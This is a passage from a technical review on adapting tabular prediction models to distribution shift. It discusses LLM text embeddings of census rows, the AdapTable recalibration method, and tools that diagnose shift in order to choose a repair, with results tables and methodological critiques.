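Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried to make models easier to adapt with a few labels. They wrote each census row as text, in sentences such as "The [feature name] is [value]", and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network on one state to predict the outcome from the embedding, and fine-tuned it on 32 labelled rows from another state, leaving the language model unchanged.

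They tested 7,650 pairs of states, 2,550 each for income, mobility and public coverage. The score was macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each outcome and counts both outcomes equally. Every method, including XGBoost, also had 32 labelled target rows to choose its settings. The table covers only pairs where the best method led the next by more than one point, and shows how often the embedding network beat methods using ordinary columns.

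| Task | Wins without fine-tuning | Wins with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Mobility | 78% | 86% |
| Public coverage | 45% | 56% |

Fine-tuning helped most where conditional shift was severe. In public coverage it raised macro F1 by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the largest conditional shifts, to 2.2 points above XGBoost, compared with 1.2 points on average over all pairs. In mobility and public coverage, fine-tuning on half of 64 target labels and choosing settings with the other half was clearly better than using all 64 to choose settings. In income it was only marginally better.

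XGBoost didn't train on the extra 32 rows, so its comparison with the fine-tuned network doesn't separate the value of embeddings from the value of labels. Labelling can also require checking more than 64 rows, because the rows for choosing settings were balanced between the two outcomes. Finding 16 high earners in Puerto Rico would mean checking about 150 workers.

Zeng and colleagues conjecture that embeddings reduce conditional shift because the language model contains world knowledge. But people with identical rows get the same embedding in every state. If the embedding preserves the information in a row, outcome rates given the embedding change between states by exactly as much as outcome rates given the columns. An embedding may still make the change easier to learn from a few labels, which would be consistent with the uneven results without fine-tuning.

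They also tried adding an embedding of Wikipedia's description of each state's economy, which does differ between states. With fine-tuning, it raised the average score in public coverage by 1.4 points, but it lowered scores in mobility. The results were probably mixed because each network trained on a single state, where every row had the same description, so it could not learn how differences in the description relate to outcomes.

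### Adapting without target outcomes

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using only unlabelled target rows. Many methods developed for images train the model to be more confident in its predictions or retrain it on those predictions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) identifies unreliable self-supervision as a weakness of adapting ordinary models in this way. If the model is confidently wrong, such training can make it worse.

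In *AdapTable*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested six of these methods with an MLP on six TableShift tasks. None raised macro F1 by more than half a point on any task. The researchers argue that a network's internal features group images by label but don't do the same for table rows, so the methods have no clear clusters to use.

Their own method, AdapTable, adjusts the predictions without changing the model, so it also works with boosted trees. A separate network first makes each prediction more or less confident, depending on how the columns have shifted. AdapTable then estimates the target's base rate from batches of 64 rows, recalibrates each prediction to that rate, and averages the predictions from before and after recalibration. If the base rate rose from 30% to 50%, a prediction of 0.20 would become 0.37 after recalibration and 0.28 after averaging.

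| Task | MLP, macro F1 (%) | MLP with AdapTable (%) | CatBoost (%) | CatBoost with AdapTable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 38.2 | 64.5 | 51.7 | 65.4 |
| Voting | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| Readmission | 60.2 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Death in hospital | 58.1 | 65.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| Blood lead | 47.9 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 61.7 |
| Diabetes | 55.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 62.5 |

Some of these large gains may have little to do with shift. To estimate the base rate, AdapTable divides each predicted probability by the source base rate of that outcome, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. In the two-group example, if we ignore the confidence step, AdapTable would estimate a base rate of about 47% for the source data, although the true rate is 30%. It would raise a correct prediction of 0.20 to 0.27 even though there was no shift.

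Predicting the rarer outcome more often tends to raise macro F1 for a model tuned for accuracy. A developer could do this by using source data to choose a lower decision threshold, so a fair comparison would give the unadapted models a threshold chosen for macro F1. Like any method without target outcomes, AdapTable can't detect a pure conditional shift.

### Choosing a repair from a diagnosis

Cai and colleagues designed DISDE partly to guide such choices, since collecting and labelling new data can cost much more than changing a model. *dashi* (2026), a Python library for describing shifts, comes with more direct advice. This is to monitor each data source separately, recalibrate or fine-tune the model for sources that differ, and restrict its use if it still doesn't transfer well enough.

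*CausalShift* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, automates more of the process with software that estimates how much of a performance loss comes from covariate shift and how much from conditional shift, then selects a repair. If the type of shift is mixed or uncertain, it can fall back on conformal prediction, which gives a range of plausible answers instead of a single one.

The reported gains are on artificial problems. CausalShift narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy by 19.9 points on simulated data and by 72.5 points on images of digits with a misleading colour cue. On five ACS tasks with shifts between places, it only matched ordinary training. The preprint describes these shifts as mild, so there may have been little to repair, but the result provides no evidence that diagnosis improves repairs on real tables.

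A correct diagnosis can also point to the wrong repair. In the age test, DISDE's largest term indicated a need for new data, but reweighting worked well. Researchers could measure how often this happens by applying every repair to a large set of pairs, such as the 7,650 used by Zeng and colleagues, and checking whether the diagnosis identifies the best repair more often than always choosing the same repair would.
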